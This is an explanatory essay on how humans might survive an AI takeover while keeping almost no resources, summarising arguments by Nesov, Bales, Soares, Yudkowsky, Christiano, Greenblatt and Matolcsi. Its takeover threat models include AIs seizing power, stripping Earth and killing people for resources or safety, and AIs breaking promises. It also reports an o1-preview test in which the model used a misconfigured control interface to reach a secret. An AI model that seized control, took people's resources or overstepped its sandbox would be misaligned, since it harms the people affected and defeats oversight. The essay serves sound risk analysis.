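# Surviving advanced AI with little: how humans could live on while losing almost all resources

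## What does it mean to survive advanced AI but be left with little?

Humanity could survive advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without gaining the abundance that optimists expect. In one possible future, people live in a protected area on Earth with enough food, sound housing and good medicine, and nobody harms them. AI systems use the rest of the solar system. They mine the planets, collect nearly all of the Sun's light and decide what to build. The people have no say in those decisions and no prospect of gaining one.

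Whether these people have little depends on the measure. Their *resource share*, the fraction of all usable matter, energy and wealth that humans own or control, is close to zero. Their *welfare level*, how well they live in absolute terms, could exceed that of anyone alive in 2026. A person needs only a limited amount to live well, while the total that others hold can grow enormously, so humans could live well on a tiny share. It is also possible to hold a large share and live badly.

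| | High welfare level | Low welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| **Large resource share** | Humans direct the settlement of space and live well from it | Civilisation collapses for good; the survivors have the planet to themselves and live in Stone Age poverty |
| **Small resource share** | Humans keep Earth and live well on it, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy | AI systems take so much that the survivors cannot sustain a decent society |

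Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, describes both of the small-share cases in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). In the comfortable one, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and AI systems build a galaxy-wide civilisation from the rest of the Milky Way. In the bleak one, the systems pursue resources so insatiably that what remains cannot support a society worth having. Arguments about such futures go wrong when they infer how well people will live from humanity's share of resources, or the reverse. Everyone could be rich by today's standards even if AI systems owned almost everything.

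### Nesov's thesis

Disempowerment means that humanity loses the ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and they allow that it could coexist with survival and material prosperity. They count even a long loss of influence as permanent only if no realistic way of restoring it remains. Ordinary delegation does not qualify, because people keep the means to take their decisions back.

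In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov considers what happens if AI companies stay on their present course and soon build AI that can develop technology indefinitely without human help. He thinks the most likely result is that humanity survives and lives well but never controls more than a tiny fraction of what it could have had.

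Nesov argues that farmers make animals suffer because they extract something from them, and that conquerors mistreated people for similar reasons. An AI far beyond human ability would have no use for human labour, so it would lack this motive. Species die out today mostly where protecting them is expensive or hard to coordinate, and he thinks neither would be much of an obstacle for such an AI. If it decided to keep humans, providing knowledge and technology would take almost no resources, and only matter and energy would be scarce. It would therefore have no reason to make human life worse than the allotted resources permitted.

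This outcome depends on AIs choosing to spare humans, as Nesov acknowledges. He assumes that they care about humanity at least slightly, roughly as people might care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses if saving it took trivial resources and carried no risk. How much it would take to spare humans is disputed. Nesov suggests that training on human writing, or half-successful attempts to give AI good values, might instil that much concern. He also conjectures that the first human-level AIs might hold back the construction of anything much smarter until they knew how to do it safely, which would make the systems that eventually dominate more likely to share the first ones' values. A reader who replied to the essay found this improbable and expected any AI worthy of the name to favour acceleration.

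The same reader called the outcome a fragile equilibrium. If the AIs valued humans slightly less, extinction would follow, and if they valued them slightly more, humans would get a real share of power. This seems too quick if sparing humanity takes as few resources as Nesov supposes, because a very wide range of attitudes lies between caring enough to give up a billionth of one's resources and caring enough to divide them evenly. Still, nobody knows whether future AI systems will care even enough to give up that billionth. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is much more pessimistic about the case in which people hand over power voluntarily, step by step. It argues that humans are unlikely to survive that for long, even if developers succeed in making AI do what its users want.

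Nesov's idea of survival is also looser than it first sounds. By "the future of humanity" he means everything that grows out of present civilisation, which might in time include few biological humans or none. In the discussion below the essay, he allows that an AI might use the fewest resources by scanning everyone and turning them into uploads (minds run as software), a technology that does not exist. An AI set on using even less could let the present population die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which most people alive today would not call surviving.

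### The cosmic endowment

Nesov sees the main harm as the loss of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. He puts it at about 4 billion galaxies, a figure from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They calculated how far probes launched now could travel, given that the universe's accelerating expansion is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, and multiplied the volume within range by the density of bright galaxies. Probes that leave at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4.13 billion of these galaxies. The count falls to 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%, so the 4 billion figure assumes extremely good engineering. If that figure is right, a humanity that kept the entire Milky Way would hold about one part in 4 billion of the endowment.

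Nesov singles out this loss, even though the people concerned might be healthy and content, because a superintelligence could easily fix almost any other problem they had. Giving them more matter would be harder, since the AIs themselves are short of it. A fixed amount of matter can support only so much computation, so nobody in the human portion could ever grow to match the strongest AIs. A small reserve would also limit how long people and their societies could last after the stars have burned out.

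Someone who expects to live eighty years on one planet would notice none of this. Nesov takes a far longer view and concludes that humanity should not rush to build advanced AI. Humanity has no known rival for these galaxies now, and building advanced AI would create one nearby. Waiting would lose comparatively few galaxies. He estimates that one more moves out of reach every few years, which adds up to some hundreds out of 4 billion over a thousand years.

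### Power over and power to

Nesov says less about how AI systems would come to be in charge. The most discussed way is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. Writers fear a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what its developers intended. Bales shows that humans do not necessarily lose whatever power such systems gain.

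"Power" has two meanings in the argument. One party has *power over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it otherwise would not do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, such as feeding a family or curing a disease. Bales calls illegitimate power over another person domination, and the dominated person always loses by it. (He sets aside benign cases, such as a basketball coach who directs players with their consent and for their good.) But several people can gain *power to* at once. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do many new things, and the cured patients can also do more.

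The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This reason concerns "power to", the ability to achieve goals, and does not by itself imply that humans end up with less.

Closing the gap requires further premises, most of them about the scope of the AI's goals. A stock-trading system that only has to advise on a single trade within the next minute needs few resources and has no reason to influence how civilisation develops. A system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more resources, and when a resource is limited, it gains at other people's expense. Bales argues that controlling people, by contrast, is useful only to an AI that is strong enough to impose control but weak enough to still benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. A much stronger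 system might have no reason to control people, but it could still take the resources they live on.

If humans do lose power, the effect on their welfare depends on how they lose it. Besides domination, Bales describes *incapacitation*, where people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement*, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Incapacitation lowers welfare, but disenfranchisement may not. In his galactic example, humans run a flourishing society in their own corner while AI systems decide everything else. Bales concedes that some people would not call this disempowerment, and he leaves the question partly open because the choice of word depends on how bad one thinks the situation is.

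Much seems to depend on whether the territory left to humans is secure. People who keep their territory only as long as a stronger neighbour allows it do not control their own future, however well they govern themselves in the meantime. Bales notes that on one established view in political philosophy, the mere ability to interfere counts as domination. On whether AI systems will have boundless goals and the means to pursue them, he finds the existing arguments speculative, and he regards the likelihood of takeover as unsettled.

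### Existential risk without extinction

A future with billions of comfortable survivors can still qualify as an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Survival with little falls under the second part of this definition. He called a permanent collapse into poverty a "crunch". In a "shriek", the world attains very advanced technology but realises only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance because a badly programmed superintelligence has taken over. In a "whimper", civilisation evolves gradually until the things people value have disappeared or exist only to a tiny degree.

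If humans live comfortably but with a small share of resources, it is unclear whether that outcome counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. It forfeits potential on an astronomical scale, but in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) Bostrom also requires an existential risk to be at least "crushing" in severity, which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. People with good housing and medicine have suffered no such reduction, unless we compare their lives with the far longer and richer ones they might have had.

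How much potential is lost also depends on whose potential counts. Bostrom deliberately refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, because he sees nothing catastrophic in descendants who differ from present humans. AI systems built on Earth might therefore qualify too. Most of the potential would survive if their civilisation were full of worthwhile lives, though humans would have lost their part in it, and nearly all of it would be gone if that civilisation contained nothing of value. Nesov avoids the ambiguity by excluding alien AIs from the future of humanity unless humanity, on reflection, would endorse them as a good part of it. Any moral ranking of these outcomes against extinction or a good future has to take a position on whose potential counts, which can't be settled by counting the galaxies humans control.

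Humanity could end up with so small a share in four ways. In a takeover, AI systems seize power and decide what to leave humans. In a market economy, without any seizure, machines could undercut human workers until wages collapse, while people's savings shrink as a fraction of total wealth because others' wealth grows faster (dilution). Expropriation, the taking of property without consent or fair payment, could remove the assets that people without wages would depend on. And governments that draw their revenue from AI instead of their citizens' work could stop providing for people they do not need.

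## If space holds so much, why would an AI take what humans need?

After a takeover, people would have only what the AI systems in charge left them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, considers the harshest case in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He supposes that an AI is completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life and has goals that more resources would help it achieve. He argues, for three reasons, that such an AI would kill everyone as a side effect of using what people live on.

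The first is the energy stored in living things. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its first probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. Soares argues that it could harvest the biosphere as well as the far larger supply of energy in the rest of the universe, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. The gain would be small, though, because by his figure all life on Earth stores about ten days of the planet's sunlight, an amount of energy that the Sun emits in less than half a millisecond.

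An AI could also kill people indirectly by enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze if this happens, but it might not. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), such a sphere has to radiate away the energy it consumes as waste heat, probably mostly in the infrared. If the collectors were inside Earth's orbit and radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before. But crops cannot grow on infrared, so people would starve even if they didn't freeze.

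Soares's last reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might be no threat to the first, but a rival superintelligence could be, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever. A commenter on the essay disputed this, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' own bodies, and that the AI's society would already have such guards everywhere.

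Soares's essay covers only an AI with no concern for people at all, a narrower claim than readers often take from it. He believes for other reasons that giving an AI even a tiny, lasting concern for humans is almost as hard as making it fully share human aims. When questioned, he allowed that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in a zoo kept by aliens. He had not thought much about which, because he cares mainly about the loss of the cosmic endowment. He and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky are blunter with the general public. In the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they treat survival as a niche scenario and expect the AI to consume the Earth.

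### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

People who want AI development to go as fast as possible often argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone and hardly notice. Yudkowsky responds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* by calculating how much of the Sun's light reaches Earth. The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth intercepts a fraction equal to (r/2d)², where r is Earth's radius (about 6.4 million metres) and d is Earth's distance from the Sun (about 150 billion metres). This is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

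An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth would therefore give up one part in 2.2 billion of its income from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, and he would still say no. (Offering to trade for the light does not help either, Yudkowsky argues, if the AI can make more with it than humans can.)

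Keeping people alive would take even less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 billion watts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ reach Earth. Human bodies need about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about one part in 500 trillion of what the Sun emits. The 100 watts covers only the energy in food. Growing that food, heating homes and running hospitals take much more. But even at a thousand times as much, or 100 kilowatts each, humanity would need only about half a percent of Earth's sunlight.

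Yudkowsky gives the 800-gigawatt figure to show how little the size of the solar system matters. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive in a far smaller solar system than this one, and a larger one would not help if the AI had no such wish. He qualifies the Arnault comparison in the same way. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit or a Lego set, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The comparison shows that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do so, but it leaves open whether an AI would have some other reason to leave humans what they need.

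Readers attacked the example anyway in the comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and another put the total at around $100 million. Others objected that humans would be asking only to keep what they already have, not for a gift. I doubt that either point weakens the narrow claim, since both rely on motives that an indifferent AI lacks by definition. A better objection applies Yudkowsky's logic to killing. One reader observed that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but has no reason to if the gain isn't worth even that small effort. Similarly, an AI would have reason to kill people only if the benefit outweighed the effort, however small.

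The argument also holds only if at least one superintelligence wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because AI companies profit from systems that persist at hard problems. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. As an example of such persistence, he cites a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured control interface, launched a new copy of the program and had it print out the secret text.

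An AI's persistence in one test is weak evidence that AI systems would want unlimited resources. A reader countered with the example of AlphaGo, a program that often gives away points late in a game of Go it is sure to win, because it was trained to win by any margin. Powerful AI systems could have similarly limited aims, but that would keep sunlight reaching Earth only if all of them had such aims, or if those that did restrained the rest.

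### Why delay costs more than sunlight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, complained in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares had not said how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that the gain was between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the AI's eventual resources. Most of it would come from expanding sooner, since industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and keeping the planet livable would slow the AI down. Christiano put the delay at "more like a month than a year". In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of all the resources they could ever reach.

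Christiano considers damage to Earth's climate from rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. The energy technology uses ends up as heat, and power brought in from space warms the planet further, as *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion from the Sun. If fusion or collectors in space allowed consumption to double thirteen times, it would reach the amount Earth absorbs. Earth would then have to warm by about 50 °C, because the heat a planet sheds is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. An AI economy that doubled every month would reach that point in just over a year. The AI could build its heavy industry on the Moon or Mercury instead, but starting there takes longer.

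A delay loses resources because galaxies keep moving out of reach. If one of Nesov's 4 billion galaxies is lost every three years, a month's delay loses a thirty-sixth of a galaxy, or about 7 parts in a trillion of the total, which is within Christiano's range.

Leaving Earth its sunlight would take a far smaller share of an AI's resources than a month's delay. Yudkowsky's one part in 2.2 billion is a fraction of a single star's output, and there are 4 × 10²⁰ stars in 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. The gap in the Dyson sphere would therefore take about 10⁻³⁰ of everything within reach, which is more than a billion billion times less than the month's delay. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt similarly argues that giving humans an entire star a few decades after the takeover would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of galactic resources, so most of the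 loss would come from the early delay.

Nobody has derived the estimate of a month from a detailed model of how an AI economy would grow. Christiano says the delay depends heavily on how fast the transition goes, and he thinks the very sudden transition that MIRI researchers expect would shorten it to hours or days. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. But the conclusion holds even if a month is far too short, because at the rate above the loss from a ten-year delay would still be only about one part in a billion.

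People disagree about whether a billionth is small. A month's delay forfeits the equivalent of almost 3 billion stars. One of Greenblatt's readers argued that an AI that cared slightly about Earth might still prefer the stars, just as a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to devote a small fraction of its resources to people, however much that fraction could otherwise achieve. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not keep humans. Needing only a small share of an AI's resources therefore helps people only if the amount it is willing to give them grows with its total resources.

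### What each price buys

Greenblatt's estimates imply a ranking of what an AI might leave, from the most expensive option to the cheapest.

| What humans are left with | What the AI has to do | Rough cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An intact Earth | Do more of its industrial growth in space | A delay of under three years, probably under one; probably less than a billionth of resources |
| Shelters on a ruined Earth | Build and supply the shelters, and get everyone inside before the environment fails | A delay of probably under a month; well under a billionth |
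| Running uploads | Scan people's brains before they die, then run the copies | Perhaps a trillionth |
| Stored uploads | Scan people and keep the data | Slightly less than running them |

An AI could build the shelters without slowing down much at first. It would expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build them, pause while it moved people in, and then resume expanding while the oceans boiled outside. Greenblatt's estimate of "perhaps a trillionth" for uploads makes uploading look much less demanding than sheltering people. In later comments he said the difference was smaller, because an AI would also have to gather people for scanning, which seemed to him to cause a comparable delay.

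Many people would not regard an upload as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading someone against their will as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. He also counts a stored copy that nobody ever runs as death. But he expects that an AI that made the copies would run them if it had even a slight motive to, since running them takes so few resources. Another reader suspected that an AI might prefer storage, because it could offer the copies to any aliens it met later and rebuild the solar system if they wanted it.

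These figures cover only the short period in which the AI is still building its industry on or near Earth. People in shelters might live miserably for the first few years, but afterwards the AI would have enough resources to give them almost anything, including a new planet. The same is true for uploads that are being run, whose surroundings would be software. People could therefore still live well in the long run under an option that ranks low in the table, but they would lose the Earth, with its wild animals and everything people have built on it, and nobody could fully restore that.

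### When sparing humans stops being cheap

All of these estimates assume a patient AI in secure control. Christiano thinks that if humans die after a takeover, the most likely cause is powerful AI systems fighting each other. The AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, since one or another of them gets the resources in the end. But an AI that falls a few days behind its rivals could lose most of its own share, so it might strip the Earth to keep up, even if every competitor would have preferred to leave people alone. Greenblatt makes the same exception for an industrial race in which the AIs cannot coordinate.

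If the AIs reached a settlement, they would again give up less by leaving humans what they need, but the settlement might not include humans. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* noted that several AIs could divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared them to the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still conquered other peoples.

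An impatient AI would also lose more by sparing humans. Suppose an AI values a resource a tenth less for every year it has to wait. A month's delay would then lose it nearly 1% of everything it hopes to gain, over a billion times more than a perfectly patient AI would lose. A slight concern for humans would not be enough to justify that loss. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place, because they have less to gain from a distant future in space and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

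Humans could still hurt a weak AI. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. An AI only a little more capable than humanity could not reduce the risk so easily. People could launch missiles at its data centres or build a competitor, and it might kill large numbers of them to carry out a threat or to be safe from attack. John Clark Levin, who disagrees with parts of Greenblatt's analysis in a post on LessWrong, thinks people would fight back long before industry killed them by accident, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

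Greenblatt doubts that mass killing would usually help a weak AI. Human coups tend to kill surprisingly few people, and an AI that killed many people early would provoke a stronger response than one that slowly accumulated control. His critics reply that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule or need other countries to keep trading with them, and an AI might not want subjects or need trade. If Greenblatt is right, the fighting leaves most people alive, and once the AI is secure, it has no military reason to kill them.

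## What could lead a dominant AI to leave humans something?

A secure AI might have no reason to kill people, but it would still need a reason to give up even the few resources that their survival requires. It might care slightly about people, someone else might offer it something in return for keeping them alive, or it might suspect that a more powerful civilisation is testing it.

### Slight care

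Many horses outlived their economic usefulness because some people like having them around, and a dominant AI might keep humans for the same reason. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI would spare humans if it preferred having them around to having whatever it could build from their bodies. But he thinks nobody knows how to give an AI that preference.

Christiano thinks an AI could come to care slightly about humans without anyone aiming for it. A trillionth of the world's annual economic output of roughly $100 trillion is about $100. In a comment on Soares's essay, he points out that humanity would willingly spend far more than that on many minor causes, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. Human preferences are messy, and people care at least a little about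 almost anything they have heard of. If an AI's preferences were similarly messy, it might care a little about the civilisation that built it. On Christiano's estimate of the resources an AI would have to give up for humans to survive, that could be enough.

In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano described the attitude he had in mind, which he called kindness for want of a better word. A kind agent cares at least a tiny bit about whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want. People treat cows this way, he argues. They kill cows for meat but would not kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would collectively give much more than a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of weak creatures. Since humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they have this much kindness, Christiano finds it strange to be confident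 that AI systems will have a million times less.

Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a string of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who was related to whom, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI with a different history would probably lack these influences. Christiano thinks the length of this list counts against this argument. If ten unrelated things pushed humans towards kindness, other things would probably push other minds towards it too. For example, AI systems learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and their developers then reward them for behaving kindly.

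He concedes that if training kept punishing kindness after an AI had become smart enough to see when kindness was a handicap, the kindness would eventually disappear. Competition could have the same effect later. The AI that ends up in control may be the product of many generations of AIs designing better AIs, and a trait that uses up resources without helping an AI win would tend to die out. This worry is weaker if one system wins early and takes care to pass its values on.

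### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it would build an improved substitute for them. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it, for instance by removing the suffering of wild animals.

He and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's online companion. They imagine an AI that has "free people getting what they want" as one preference among billions and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. That phrase can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes,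 tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. These are only illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect reality to be stranger.

Their argument depends on the distinction between an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight and an AI that has only some human values. The first would give people a small but good future, while the second might produce something terrible even if it gave those values a large weight. Yudkowsky's example of the second is an AI that shares every human value except the desire for novelty, so it would find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

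Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might have similar plans for people. Christiano considers this attitude unusual. He thinks most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. He adds that an AI would not need to solve moral philosophy to work out that humans object to being killed.

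The exchange led Soares to take slightly more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep the people who already exist and reshape them to its taste. Another participant suggested that, after enough thought, an AI might stop giving special weight to existing creatures because it could create others it liked better. Christiano doubts that people would abandon nearly all of their kindness after reflection, but nobody can check this for humans, let alone for an AI that does not exist yet.

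How well people would live depends on whether Christiano or Soares is right. The kindness Christiano describes would give people comfort and considerable freedom, because people want both. The concern Soares describes guarantees only that something humanlike continues to exist. There are also cases in between. Many owners care a great deal about their horses, feeding them well and paying for vets, but they also decide where the horses live, which ones may breed and when to put them down.

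### Payment by aliens

An AI that didn't care about humans might still keep them as goods to trade. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains to sell to any aliens it met. The buyers might then revive the scanned people as uploads and give them somewhere to live.

The buyers are probably far away, however. David Matolcsi (2024) estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding alien civilisation is at least 100 million light years from Earth, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have arrived. Even if the aliens and the AI expanded towards each other at almost the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. An AI that only wanted something to sell would have little reason to house living people for that long when it could store information about them instead.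 It might keep people alive if it expected the buyers to value those who had survived in the flesh more than copies.

The buyers would decide how the people they bought would live. They might be compassionate, or they might want humans for purposes that humans would hate. Soares expects many parties to bid and thinks few of them would be humanity's friends, so he predicts that anyone revived this way would find the result weird rather than nice. He also objects to calling this hope a trade between humans and the AI, because by then humans would have nothing to offer and no part in the negotiations, and their fate would depend on the charity of strangers.

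### Trade without contact

Humans could not rely on an ordinary bargain with a dominant AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that AIs are unlikely to have anything like a human sense of honour. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since people could not punish it if it didn't.

Some people who study decision theory put their hope in *acausal trade*, a form of cooperation between parties that never meet or communicate. Each party predicts what the other will do and acts on the prediction. Suppose Ana and Ben live on islands that have no contact. Ana wants more oak trees in the world, wherever they grow, and Ben wants more herons. Oaks grow well on Ben's island, and herons nest easily on Ana's. Each knows exactly how the other thinks.

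Ben will plant oaks only if he predicts that Ana will shelter herons. She loses 1 unit of whatever she values by sheltering them but gains 5 from his oaks, so she is 4 units better off if she is the kind of person who shelters herons under these conditions. Ben is in the same position, so both gain even though nothing either of them does ever reaches the other's island.

This kind of cooperation works only if each side's action depends on what the other would do. Soares imagines an AI playing against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock will do the same thing whatever the AI does, so the AI gains nothing by cooperating. He thinks people are in the rock's position if they release an AI without being able to tell whether it would repay them. They would already have given it everything, so it would gain nothing more by repaying them.

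An AI might also reject this way of reasoning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that agents who reason acausally may do best by their own standards but still not be the ones selection favours. An AI could become dominant because it was good at business, science and war, and might have no interest in bargains with parties it can never observe.

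### The simulation bargain

Matolcsi proposes a trading partner that does have something to offer, a civilisation much like ours that built AI safely and then settled a large part of the universe. He was replying to an essay in which Soares argued that decision theory would not save humanity.

That civilisation would spend a small part of its wealth running many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. In some of them, a misaligned AI would take over, and the simulators would watch what it did. To pass the test, the AI would have to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people otherwise unharmed, and alter its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it did all this, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed people, or first tried to find out whether it was in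 a simulation, they would stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI that took over the real world could not rule out that it was in one of these tests. Suppose it values every planet equally and would have to give up one to spare humans.

| | The world is real | The world is a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI spares humans** | It loses 1 planet | It gains 10 planets |
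| **The AI does not spare them** | It loses nothing | It gains nothing |

If the AI thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is *p*, then by sparing humans it gains 10*p* planets on average and loses 1 − *p*. The gain exceeds the loss when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A bigger reward lowers this threshold, to about 0.1% for a reward of 1,000 planets.

The AI would eventually learn that its world was real, because nobody would bother to simulate a whole universe for it to conquer. But by then it would already have changed its own code, so it would still leave the humans on Earth alone.

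Matolcsi accepts that leaving humans a planet could make the AI lose more than the planet itself, because it could slow the AI's start. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of everything within its reach, and thinks enough people would pledge more than that to save their families.

#### Can the successful civilisations afford it?

How often civilisations succeed matters more than how many simulations they run. Suppose one civilisation succeeds for every thousand that lose control to an AI, and the successful one runs a hundred simulations. An AI that has just taken over then has a 100 in 1,100 chance of being in a simulation, which is the 1/11 at which it breaks even. The successful civilisation gives out a hundred rewards of ten planets each, and the thousand real AIs give up the same total of 1,000 planets. Running more simulations with smaller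 rewards would not change this total. To persuade an AI that simply adds up planets, the successful civilisations have to give out more planets than the victorious AIs give up.

Soares doubts that they could. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success can't conclude that one civilisation in five succeeds, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed in one direction. He frames the problem using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which random events split the world into branches. If humanity in a failed branch had been 75 coin tosses away from success, there would be about 4 × 10²² failed branches for every successful one. At one planet per failure, the successful branch would have to provide almost a hundred planets for each of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars it could reach.

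Matolcsi thinks success cannot be that rare. Illnesses, wars and political accidents can change a great deal within a few years, and random events decades earlier determine which people are born. He told Soares that if the outcome were so fixed, work on AI safety could hardly affect it. Soares replied that it makes sense to act when you don't know which way things are fixed. He added that 75 coin tosses marked the point at which survivors could no longer buy a single star, and was not meant as an estimate of humanity's position.

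Going further back in history gives a larger number of successful civilisations, but they would be less closely related to the people who need saving and would have many more doomed populations to choose from. Matolcsi argues that the rescuers need not be close relatives, only similar enough to us that, before they succeeded, they also feared failure and thought of insuring against it.

#### Would the AI believe it, and would anyone pay?

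Soares's original essay gave other reasons for doubt. An AI could notice that its surroundings contained far more computing power than a simulation was likely to provide. Simulators might also reward anything, including an AI ruthlessly pursuing its own goals, so he saw no particular reason to expect them to reward kindness. Matolcsi answers that the simulators he has in mind would be vastly more capable than humans today and could build real planets under a false sky if necessary. He also thinks an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this moment would think first of the descendants of people like us.

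One commenter proposed that a victorious AI could counter this by running its own simulations, which take little compute, in which young AIs do well by ignoring humans. Matolcsi replies that the rewards take more resources than the simulations, and that the AI would be competing with people who are willing to give up many planets to save one Earth. An AI that valued all planets equally would not give up that many just to avoid sparing people.

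It is less clear that future people would keep promises made now. Another commenter compared such promises to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks the adult would probably keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. He wants to make such a promise now because he suspects he will feel less strongly about it once his friends are safe. His critic countered that a hundred-millionth may not seem small to people who value every extra galaxy as much as the first.

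After Matolcsi offered a bet, he and Soares resolved some of their disagreement in private. Soares withdrew his argument that the simulators could not guess accurately enough which AIs to imitate, because they could wait for a real alien species to build an AI and test that one. He also agreed that misaligned AIs should be willing to accept the trade if the simulations were convincing. But he still thinks the scheme is a roundabout way of selling humans to aliens. Aliens willing to give two stars to an AI that gave its makers one could instead reveal themselves, buy the makers for one star and give them the other. Soares still expects aliens to act mostly on whim, although he concedes that aliens who honour a bargain would not be vanishingly rare.

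The concession makes the bargain more plausible, but the bargain still works only if the AI takes the argument seriously and can guess the wishes of whoever would reward it. It also protects people only once the AI's position is secure. Matolcsi warns that an AI still racing to take over would care much less about losing part of a ten-planet reward than about losing the universe.

### Why survival may not buy a share

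The simulation bargain works because humans ask for so little. Soares considers a version in which humans demand half the universe and promise to reward simulated AIs with 1% of it. The AI would refuse, because he scores keeping the whole universe as 1 and keeping half plus the 1% reward as 0.51. Matolcsi accepts this reasoning, so he asks for one planet and offers ten in return.

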